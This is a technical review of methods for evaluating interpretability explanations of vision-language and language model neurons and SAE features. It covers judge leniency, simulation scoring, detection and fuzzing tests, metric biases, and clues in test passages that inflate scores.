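After 100 steps, the connector has seen only 800 examples and can have learned very little. Krojer and colleagues call the rate at this step near-random. In the location task, the model learns to answer questions like "Where is the dog?" with "top" or "bottom", so it doesn't need to describe anything. None of a patch's five nearest words match the baseline's for the same patch. Yet 38% of patches pass, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". If the five words were independent, each would need to fit only about 9% of the time to produce that rate.

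Krojer and colleagues do not correct their headline rate for accidental passes. The estimates below, which are not theirs, do so with the Rogan-Gladen formula. If the rule passes every patch that really is readable, the baseline of 72.3% falls to about 69% with a false-pass rate of 11.7%, and to about 55% with a false-pass rate of 38.1%. If the rule instead misses one readable patch in ten, the estimates are about 77% and 66%. The estimated share of readable patches stays above half in all four cases, at least for this model.

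The true false-pass rate for this model could be much lower than 38%, because some of the passes it counts as false may be correct. A model that has learned to tell top from bottom could well represent "upper" in a patch near the top of the image, and a lens that returns "upper" would then be right. "Background" may likewise reflect something the model needs to find the object.

The 12%, on the other hand, may be too low for a fully trained model, because its mistakes are more plausible than the odd words a barely trained connector tends to produce. If a trained model represents a spoon and the lens returns "fork", the judge may well find a connection with the table. Neither rate necessarily applies to other models, but the 33–35% averages of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B look fragile, since the location model reached 38% mostly with generic words.

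In another experiment, Krojer and colleagues kept only a thousandth of the stored activations, chosen at random. The interpretability rate, averaged over three models, fell from 71.6% to 58.4%. When they kept one in a hundred, it was 67.3%. They explain that a smaller collection makes the descriptions less precise but doesn't change whether a token is interpretable. That reading is reasonable, and it means that the headline rate hardly distinguishes between an exact description and a rough one.

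### Arguments for a loose rule

A strict rule would miss real meaning. Earlier studies often checked visual tokens against a closed list of object names, which would reject "belfry" for a patch labelled "tower". LatentLens also returns words whose relevance is clear only in context. For a patch of a building, one match was "stories", from a phrase about a building with many stories. Krojer and colleagues looked at 50 patches that the judge had passed and found that the words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases and misled in 8%. Because the judge never saw those words, the researchers think the reported rates may even be too low.

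Some global matches may also be correct, because vision models sometimes use patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. If a patch of sky serves this purpose, "bus" may be a correct reading of its visual token. Researchers could test this by comparing the match rate for words from the same image with the match rate for words from other images. Rejecting all global matches would discard the correct readings along with the accidental ones.

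Krojer and colleagues applied the same rule to all three lenses, so a generous judge can't by itself explain why LatentLens came out ahead. But the lenses draw on different words, which makes an accidental match more likely for LatentLens. It returns whole words from descriptions of pictures, which have a fair chance of fitting any photo, while the logit lens draws on the model's entire vocabulary, including programming terms and parts of words. This difference in vocabulary probably explains only a small part of LatentLens's 44-point lead over the logit lens, because after 100 training steps LatentLens drew on the same descriptions and still reached only 12%.

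A reviewer pressed Krojer and colleagues on a separate question, whether the model uses what the lens finds. They replied that they do not know whether the matching words influence the model's behaviour. They had tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some models behaved strangely and they left the results out. They argued that one paper can establish a pattern thoroughly across many models and leave its effects to another paper, as long as it claims little about those effects.

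That division of labour is reasonable, but the share of interpretable tokens is a poor measure of how well a model understands images. In tests, the language model LLaMA3-8B had more interpretable tokens with the vision encoder DINOv2 (77.4%) than with SigLIP (62.3%), but its captions scored much lower with DINOv2, at 4.5 out of 10 compared with 7.0.

### Reuse of the judge

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) reused the same judge and any-of-five rule to evaluate a new lens. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions) that vision-language models use to read printed text. They combined the weights of these heads into one matrix and applied it to a visual token before using the logit lens. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens had done badly, the new lens scored 40.5 points higher on average. The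 two lenses scored about the same on three other models.

Reusing a rule makes results comparable, but it also carries the rule's leniency into the next paper. Feucht and colleagues also used a second test, on photos in which people had outlined every object. They checked whether the lens gave "orange" a high probability on the patches that contain the orange and a low one elsewhere. Their score was the area shared by the outline and the lens's selection, divided by the area covered by either, which is the same kind of measure that singled out "pet" among the six animal pictures.

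On Qwen3-VL-8B, the new lens scored 0.190, the plain logit lens 0.161, and a version built from randomly chosen heads 0.167. Feucht and colleagues call these scores quite low and suggest that this may be partly because the model stores whole-image information in arbitrary patches. The lens was far better at detecting whether an object was anywhere in the image. Scores from a judge that accepts global words don't distinguish between these two abilities. The gains can't be compared directly with the 40.5 points, which come from a different model and a different rival lens. Feucht and colleagues also edited the activations. In one case they replaced "ant" with "iPod", and the model then described an iPod on a plant stem.

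### Rating scales for SAE features

Researchers faced the question of how close a match has to be before LatentLens. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on a single-layer language model, and one of them rated SAE features and ordinary neurons by hand without knowing which were which. The score reflected the rater's confidence in an explanation, how well the activations fitted it, whether the effect on the model's next word matched it, and how specific it was. The rater scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons. The median for feature ranges was 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but called this threshold very subjective. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

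Hand rating is slow, so the next year's work used a language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a feature's description matched passages that activated the feature. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to something far from the highlighted words.
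- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to text near them.
- 3: it "cleanly identifies the activating text".

LatentLens's categories correspond roughly to this scale. A global match resembles a 1, many abstract matches resemble a 1 or a 2, and only a good concrete match resembles a 3, so LatentLens's rule is close to passing everything graded 1 or higher. Templeton and colleagues kept the four grades separate and plotted them against activation strength, so readers can see how many activations a strict threshold would exclude.

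They tested this scale on four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain sciences. They chose features with straightforward interpretations and warned that the four were not representative. The scale also covers only passages where the feature is active, so it misses mentions of the bridge that don't activate the feature.

The choice of examples can make features look cleaner than they are. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, and they usually fit the feature's description less well. In 2023, Anthropic divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and took the same number of examples from each, which gives strong activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, objects to naming features after their strongest examples, and argues that most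 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature have nothing to do with the bridge. It suggests labelling each group of examples with the share of all activations it represents. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) finds that crowdsourced ratings also rely on the strongest examples and are noisy.

### Interpretability without an explanation

All these scales rate how well an explanation fits a feature, so a bad score may mean that the feature is meaningless or only that the explanation is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by defining a feature as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words.

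The main test is a puzzle with five short passages. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. Markers highlight the active words in the four passages and randomly chosen words in the intruder. The score is the share of puzzles in which the evaluator finds the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder puzzles themselves for 105 features of a small language model. They averaged 64%, or 78% with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. If an evaluator either recognises the intruder or guesses, 64% accuracy means recognising it 55% of the time.

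Language models can solve these puzzles in place of humans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features correlated with the human scores at 0.83, and usually indicated somewhat less interpretability. This agreement is more informative than the kappa for LatentLens, because every puzzle has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of relatedness. If the model and the humans had agreed on the wrong intruder, the scores would have shown the error.

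The test is still lenient in that an evaluator can pass it with only a loose idea of what the feature represents. Suppose a feature is active for pets, and the intruder is a passage about tax law. An evaluator who thinks the feature stands for animals in general will find the intruder every time. So will one who notices only that the intruder is the one formal passage. Intruders about bears or monkeys would be harder, but choosing them requires a guess at what the feature means, so the test would again depend on an explanation. The random highlighting might also reveal the intruder. A null control could check for this by taking the four other passages from four different features. If evaluators still found the intruder more than 20% of the time, they would be picking up something other than a shared concept.

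Paulo and Belrose also offer a test that takes less compute because it replaces the evaluator with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. The test measures whether an active passage is closer to other active passages than to inactive ones. Its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.42 at first, and at 0.78 after they trained the embedding model further. The test needs no written explanation when it runs, but for the further training they selected features that were easy to explain, meaning features that already did well on two tests based on written explanations.

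In a variant of the puzzle, all five passages activate the same feature, but the intruder does so to a different degree. If a feature stood for one concept that is either present or absent, its weak and strong examples would look alike, and the evaluator could only guess, with a 20% chance of being right. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four passages from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features do not simply indicate whether a single concept is present. Naming features after their strongest examples may therefore produce names that describe the weaker ones badly.

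## Explanation scores for neurons and features

If a short text correctly describes when a neuron is active, someone who has only the text should be able to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. An explanation score measures how good those predictions are. It is less subjective than a rating of relatedness, because researchers can compare each prediction with the neuron's actual activation. Its weakness is that it depends on which passages are chosen. The best-known explanation score draws half of its passages from those that activate the neuron most strongly, and a badly wrong explanation often scores perfectly on such a sample.

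### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their procedure has four steps for each neuron:

1. They run tens of thousands of short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. They show GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations, and GPT-4 writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
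3. They give only this explanation and some text to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.7 means they account for about half.

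The average score was 0.15. OpenAI reports in its summary that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. OpenAI also acknowledges in the summary that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting.

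Even these low scores come from a favourable sample, known as top-and-random, of five excerpts with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. When Bills and colleagues used only random text, the average score fell from 0.151 to 0.037, and the number of neurons scoring above 0.7 fell from 5,203 to 732.

The score includes the strongest activations for two reasons. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain nothing to predict. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts, which no short explanation can cover. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the top-and-random score as a way to check the method assuming somebody has solved this second problem. That is sensible to measure, but it means that a score of 0.8 gives little information about the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text.

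Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding measure. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average activation.

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations / change in output with the average)

If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. The score is 0 if the explanation is no more useful than the average. This measure takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

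Single neurons may be the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for weighted mixtures of neurons that would be easier to explain, adjusting each mixture to fit the simulator's predictions. In the layer they used for comparison, the mixtures had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Because the search optimised the score itself, the gap probably exaggerates how much easier the mixtures are to understand.

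### What the strongest activations hide

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Suppose 1% of passages activate this feature, half of them with "don't stop" and half with "won't stop", and another 1% contain "stop" in a different context, such as "bus stop". A simulator with the broad explanation will wrongly predict activity for "bus stop". But the five top excerpts all activate the feature, so only the five random ones can reveal the mistake. The chance that at least one of those five contains such a "stop" is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. In the other 95% of samples, the broad explanation does as well as the correct one.

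Narrow explanations can also score well. If "don't stop" activates the feature more strongly than "won't stop", all the top excerpts will contain "don't stop". GPT-4 then writes an explanation that covers only "don't stop", because it was given no other examples. The scoring excerpts usually lack "won't stop" too, since a random excerpt containing it turns up in only about 2.5% of samples.

A wrong explanation can score well even on random text if the feature is rarely active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that is active for both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A sample of ten random 64-token excerpts would contain an activating token only about 6% of the time. In the other samples the feature is never active, so "mentions of penguins" would predict its behaviour as well as the correct explanation does, provided the text doesn't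 mention penguins.

A neuron's strongest activations also depend on which texts researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in Google's language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences might share an obvious theme in one body of text and a different theme in another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two causes for the illusion that a neuron has the single meaning its strongest examples suggest. Each body of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so its strongest examples show only part of what the neuron responds to. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the few sentences that activate a neuron most strongly tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron does. They found the same illusion for weighted mixtures of neurons. If researchers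 write an explanation from one body of text and score it on the same text, the score can be high even though the explanation fails elsewhere, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a unit that earlier work had labelled with one meaning responded to several.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI proposed two tests for SAE features that need less compute, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* followed in October.

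In detection, a language model judge reads an explanation and a handful of passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI sorted each feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups and took five passages from each, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. It added 20 random passages that don't activate the feature. With 50 active and 20 inactive passages, a judge that always answers yes would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on each kind of passage, under which a judge that always answers yes scores 50%.

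Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the tokens on which the feature is active. All 70 passages activate the feature, and each has some tokens highlighted. The highlighted tokens are the active ones in 50 passages and other tokens in the remaining 20. The judge decides which passages are highlighted correctly. If a feature is active on idioms such as "over the moon", a vague explanation like "informal storytelling" might do well on detection, but it gives the judge no reason to expect the highlighting on the idiom rather than on another word.

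EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with a small commercial model at 2024 prices would cost about $125 for detection or fuzzing and $4,700 for simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. EleutherAI doesn't consider simulation the ground truth, so the correlation mostly confirms that the tests measure related things.

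Including weak activations makes detection much better at exposing narrow explanations. In the "stop" example, a judge given the narrow explanation misses half the active passages, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. But the broad explanation still gets a perfect score whenever none of the 20 inactive passages contains "stop", which happens about 82% of the time. EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness and tried a harder version that took inactive passages from features similar to the one under test. It left those results in an appendix because similar features are often active together, which the method didn't properly account for.

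Fuzzing worked less well than EleutherAI had hoped. In the individual features the researchers inspected, the judge usually failed to reject wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong markers were on random tokens. In another test, a language model wrote ten new passages from each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the new passages did not activate the feature. The explanations may have been too broad, or the model may have written poor examples.

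Researchers usually average explanation scores over features with equal weight. Zhang and Wang object that features contribute very unequally. In the median SAE they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. The features that contributed most also tended to be less interpretable. An equal-weight average can therefore overstate how much of an SAE's activity the explanations account for.

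### Explanations that scored at least 0.8

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and tested them for both kinds of error. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and put each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fit the explanation.

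On average, 64% of the strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). The neuron explained as "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday. The one explained as "color-related words" was active for violet and pink but not for magenta.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real explanations do contain information. But within this group, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). The simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any relationship.

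This test is stricter than simulation in some ways that have little to do with whether an explanation is true. It counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. It also gives rare words the same weight as common ones. If a neuron responds to all the common colours but not to magenta, the explanation "colours" will make fewer mistakes on ordinary text than in this test. The low precision is harder to dismiss, because a neuron that is inactive for Thursday does not detect days of the week.

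Some explanations are too vague to test. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. More than 30% of the explanations in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their test, so their figures don't reflect this problem.

Combining neurons raised the F1 from 0.56 to 0.73 when a simple classifier had access to 16 neurons whose explanations resembled the concept. A classifier with 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so the explanations added very little. The classifier had learned to extract the concept from whatever neurons it was given.

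A final experiment tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's behaviour. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons carry the year, then copying their activations from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues devised similar tasks for common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. In each layer they copied the activations of the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations for the concept and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

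On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the effect was far smaller than for neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept. The larger effect of this last group shows that the method can detect effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the total effect, but the explanations did not identify them.

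OpenAI had already warned in its summary that the method describes what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the output, so the causal result doesn't contradict the claims of Bills and colleagues. But it means a high explanation score is a poor guide for anyone who wants to edit or monitor a model through these neurons.

### Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues explained the units of image networks by comparing them with objects that people had outlined in photos. They highlighted the places in each image where a unit's activation was among the top 0.5% of all its values. They then measured the overlap between the highlighted area and each labelled concept across the whole dataset, dividing the area in both by the area in either (intersection over union, or IoU). They called a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU was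 above 0.04.

Suppose a unit highlights 1,000 pixels and lamps also cover 1,000 pixels. If 77 pixels are in both sets, the overlap is 77 / 1,923, which is just above 0.04. The unit counts as a lamp detector even though over 92% of the pixels it highlights aren't part of a lamp and it misses over 92% of the lamp pixels.

The threshold is still well above chance. If the unit and the lamps each cover 0.5% of all pixels at random, the expected overlap is 0.0025. The rule is easier to pass than this suggests, because each unit is matched to the best of more than a thousand concepts. But a unit that passes is probably related to the concept in some way. For example, it may respond to bright round shapes, including lamps.

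A much higher threshold would also reject good detectors of large things, because each unit highlights only 0.5% of the pixels. If the sky covers 10% of the pixels, even a unit that highlights only sky has an overlap of at most 0.05.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues justified their choice of threshold differently. They wanted to compare networks by how many detectors each contained, and they found that changing the threshold changed the counts but kept the networks in much the same order. This is a good reason to trust the comparison, but not to believe that any particular unit detects lamps or that a network's detector count means much by itself.

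### Measures that miss wrong explanations

A low threshold can make even a good measure lenient. Other measures are lenient at any threshold because they give a wrong explanation the same score as the right one. In the example of the neuron for pets, "animal" had perfect recall and "dog" had perfect precision. Even "cat" has perfect precision, though it fits only one of the three active pictures.

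Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two tests. Both start with the correct explanation of a neuron and a list of the inputs that match the explanation. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding other inputs at random, which imitates one that is too broad. A good measure should give both altered lists a lower score than the original.

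The "stop" feature shows how some common measures behave. Of 1,000 passages, 10 activate the feature. The narrow explanation fits 5 of those 10, and the broad one fits all 10 plus another 10 that don't activate it.

| Measure | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
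| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely changes because 980 of the passages neither contain "stop" nor activate the feature, and every explanation classifies those correctly. Balanced accuracy, the measure EleutherAI used for detection, falls clearly for the narrow explanation but hardly at all for the broad one. For a feature active on one passage in 10,000, the broad explanation would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.00005. Many SAE features are rarely active, so this matters in practice.

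Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 measures, using both real neurons from vision and language models and idealised ones. A measure passed if its score fell by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of the neurons in every test. The only measures to pass were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs for calling a neuron active. Precision failed the missing-labels test, recall and balanced accuracy failed the extra-labels test, and plain accuracy failed both.

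The result for correlation depends on the sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on all inputs, the extra labels lowered the score for 99.9% of real neurons. When they used a top-and-random sample, as Bills and colleagues had, the score fell for only 60%. The formula was the same, so the sampling caused the difference. The usual human study, in which people see a neuron's strongest examples and judge whether the explanation fits, did even worse. It measures only recall, which never fell when the explanation became too broad.

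These tests are a minimum requirement. A measure can pass with a tiny drop in score, and a careless explainer would not add labels at random. Oikarinen and colleagues addressed the second concern by replacing the random labels with real, broader categories, and got nearly identical results.

They also tested how well each measure ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons whose function is known. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, and AUPRC 0.84, while F1 and IoU each scored 0.81. Correlation on a top-and-random sample scored 0.66, slightly below recall at 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as F1, although it had failed the missing-labels test. So a biased measure can still be useful when most of the wrong explanations are completely wrong.

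Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using one of the five measures that passed. They have some reservations about cosine similarity, which is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### Human ratings over the full range of activations

Calculating the correlation properly means finding out which inputs in the whole dataset fit the explanation, including those that barely activate the neuron. Paying people to check 50,000 images costs about $600 per explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* describes how the same research group reduced this to $2.16.

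Most images are irrelevant to any given explanation, so the researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which ones were relevant. They showed people more of those images, then corrected for the uneven sampling. An image ten times as likely to be selected counted a tenth as much.

The researchers also had to deal with careless or confused raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate, nearly all positive labels for a rare concept would be wrong. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a concept, a single rater would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 images that don't contain it. They therefore collected three ratings per image and combined them with SigLIP's prediction to estimate the probability that the concept was present.

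The study covered 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, with explanations from five leading methods. Even the best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It is the only one of the five designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. Two methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce overly specific explanations.

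These figures depend on how the ratings are combined. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported results with and without SigLIP's guesses. On one of the classifiers, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 with the guesses and 0.15 without them, from the same ratings. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to write its explanations, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it came first either way.

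Rating errors probably lower the correlation of 0.2, and a concept that is either present or absent can't fully predict an activation that varies in strength, so the figure doesn't mean that four out of five explanations are wrong. One concept per neuron may also be too few. In an automated version of the test on the same classifier, Linear Explanations scored 0.30 with a single concept per neuron and 0.35 with an average of about two.

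## Scores that rise without a better explanation

An explanation's score should depend on how good the explanation is, but it also depends on how researchers build the test passages and on settings such as which body of text they use or which examples are randomly chosen. Changing either can raise the score while the explanation stays the same.

### Clues in the test passages

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores explanations with the results of fuzzing tests. In these tests, a language model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B in all but one test. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

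The website's code prepares these passages in a way that reveals the answers. For an active passage, it finds the token on which the feature is most active and keeps eight tokens on either side, so the peak is usually the ninth of 17 tokens. It then highlights every token with at least 30% of the peak's activation, including the peak itself. An inactive passage has no peak, so the code highlights random positions instead. But it resets the random number generator each time, so it keeps choosing the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

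Anyone can therefore take the test without reading the explanation, by answering yes if the middle token is highlighted and no if it isn't. This rule, which Chen calls explanation-free, has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

The first figure depends on highlights that Chen rebuilt from the code, because Neuronpedia stores the passages, activations and verdicts but not the highlights. The stored activations determine the highlights in active passages and the number of highlights in inactive ones. The positions of the highlights in inactive passages also depend on the random seed, which Chen had to infer. If those positions were uniformly random instead, about a fifth of inactive passages would have a highlighted middle token by chance, and the rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880. That is still above the judges' average, but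 the rule would beat the judges in only 523 of the 1,001 tests.

Another rule avoids this uncertainty by using only the number of highlighted tokens, not their positions, and it reaches 0.969. The code highlights an average of 1.9 tokens in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones. The averages differ because the code sets the number of highlights in inactive passages by counting every token that activates the feature, including weakly activating tokens that it doesn't highlight in active passages.

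Other versions of the software remove one clue but keep another. In 27 newer tests on the model Gemma 2 2B, the passages are longer and the peak can be anywhere, so the middle-token rule drops to 0.552, close to guessing. The counting rule still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges. Delphi, EleutherAI's current software for these tests, always highlights one particular position in inactive passages and rarely does so in active ones. A rule that answers no whenever that position is highlighted scores 0.978. Of the 50 examples Delphi uses to test each explanation, 10 are passages that the explaining model has already seen.

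The fuzzing test differs between papers. EleutherAI used only active passages, while *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a mixture in which half the passages are active and correctly highlighted, a quarter are active with the wrong highlights, and a quarter are inactive with random highlights. Each version can contain different clues to the right answer, so a score of 0.8 on one may not mean the same as 0.8 on another.

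### Credit for finding the right excerpt

Chen found a similar weakness in OpenAI's simulation data, using a sample of 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The published files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts before the random ones. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for all other tokens has an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, which was given the explanations.

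GPT-4 couldn't have exploited the order because it had no access to it, and Chen chose this rule after looking at the data. The comparison still shows how high a predictor can score without identifying any word that activates the neuron.

This is possible because the score is one correlation over all the tokens from all the excerpts. Activations differ between excerpts, since some have a higher average than others, and they also differ from token to token within an excerpt. Chen gives a formula that separates the two, which can be written as

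score = r_within × √((1 − A)(1 − P)) + r_between × √(A × P)

Here A is the share of the variation in the actual activations that comes from differences between the excerpts' averages, and P is the same share for the predictions. r_between measures how well the predicted averages match the actual ones, and r_within measures how well the predictions pick out the right tokens once each excerpt's average is subtracted.

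If a predictor gives every token in an excerpt the same value, P is 1 and the first term is zero. If those values exactly match the excerpts' averages, the predictor would score √A, which averages 0.288 over the 400 neurons. Because the score is the square root of A, a score of 0.288 requires an A of only about 8%.

Suppose a neuron activates on the names of days of the week, and the explanation is "text about schedules". A simulator might predict some activity throughout every excerpt about a schedule and get credit for choosing the right excerpts, although the explanation doesn't mention days. Some credit is deserved, since knowing which excerpts activate a neuron is part of understanding it. But the combined score doesn't show how much credit comes from finding the right words.

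Changing the simulator can also raise the score. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 higher than GPT-4 did with the same explanations. Differences between excerpts contributed 0.027 of that lead, and differences within excerpts contributed 0.010. Jev had no lead when Chen compared the order of the predictions instead of their size.

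### Whether the judges used the clues

A clue can be present without influencing the judges. If Neuronpedia's judges had followed the middle-token rule, they would have scored 0.979 instead of 0.838. Chen looked for passages where the rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three judges. Eleven were active passages with an unhighlighted middle token, and each judge correctly accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were inactive passages with a highlighted middle token, and the judges correctly rejected them all.

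Sixteen passages is a small sample. The judges also did somewhat better on features where the counting rule did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have noticed the number of highlights, or features that are active on only a few tokens may be easier to judge.

A clue would do more harm if it changed which features appear well explained. To test this, Chen cut new passages from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, and had Jev simulate 49 features on both the old and the new passages. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73). The clue may not explain the whole drop, because the new passages were also longer and a larger share of them were inactive.

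Chen therefore reports that the test did not show harm to the rankings, but stresses that harm remains possible. The test used one simulator and one SAE. In a trial with artificial rankings, it began to detect harm only when the clue made up about 60% of the mixture.

The simulation scores on the new passages also provide the best evidence that the explanations contain information. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features. The best rule based on a single position, the same for every feature, scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. For fuzzing, Chen worked out a repair but did not build it. It would copy the pattern of highlights from a random active passage onto each inactive one, so that using the highlights alone would be no more accurate than guessing.

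Chen proposes publishing the score of the best explanation-free rule beside every explanation score. An explanation score would count as evidence only if it beat that rule and fell to the rule's level or below when the explanations were shuffled. The first condition seems too strict. If a judge ignores the highlights' positions and scores 0.84 with real explanations but 0.5 with shuffled ones, it has clearly measured something about the explanations, even if a rule based on the positions would have scored 0.98. But shuffling alone can miss a judge that uses the positions only in doubtful cases. Such a judge might reject every passage when the explanation is irrelevant, and so score 0.5, yet still use the positions when the explanation is roughly right, so it is safer to remove the positional clue.

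This matters most for researchers who train their own judges, because training reinforces any shortcut that improves the score. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's cropped passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, but a version trained without explanations reached 0.438. On the passages without the position clue, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

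### How much the settings matter

Even when the passages contain no clues, researchers must make choices unrelated to the quality of an SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much four of these choices affect the scores, using SAEs for a small model, Pythia-160M, and a larger one, Apertus-8B. They compared four bodies of text, five random draws of example passages, two explaining models, and an original explanation with three rewordings. They also compared three SAE designs. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

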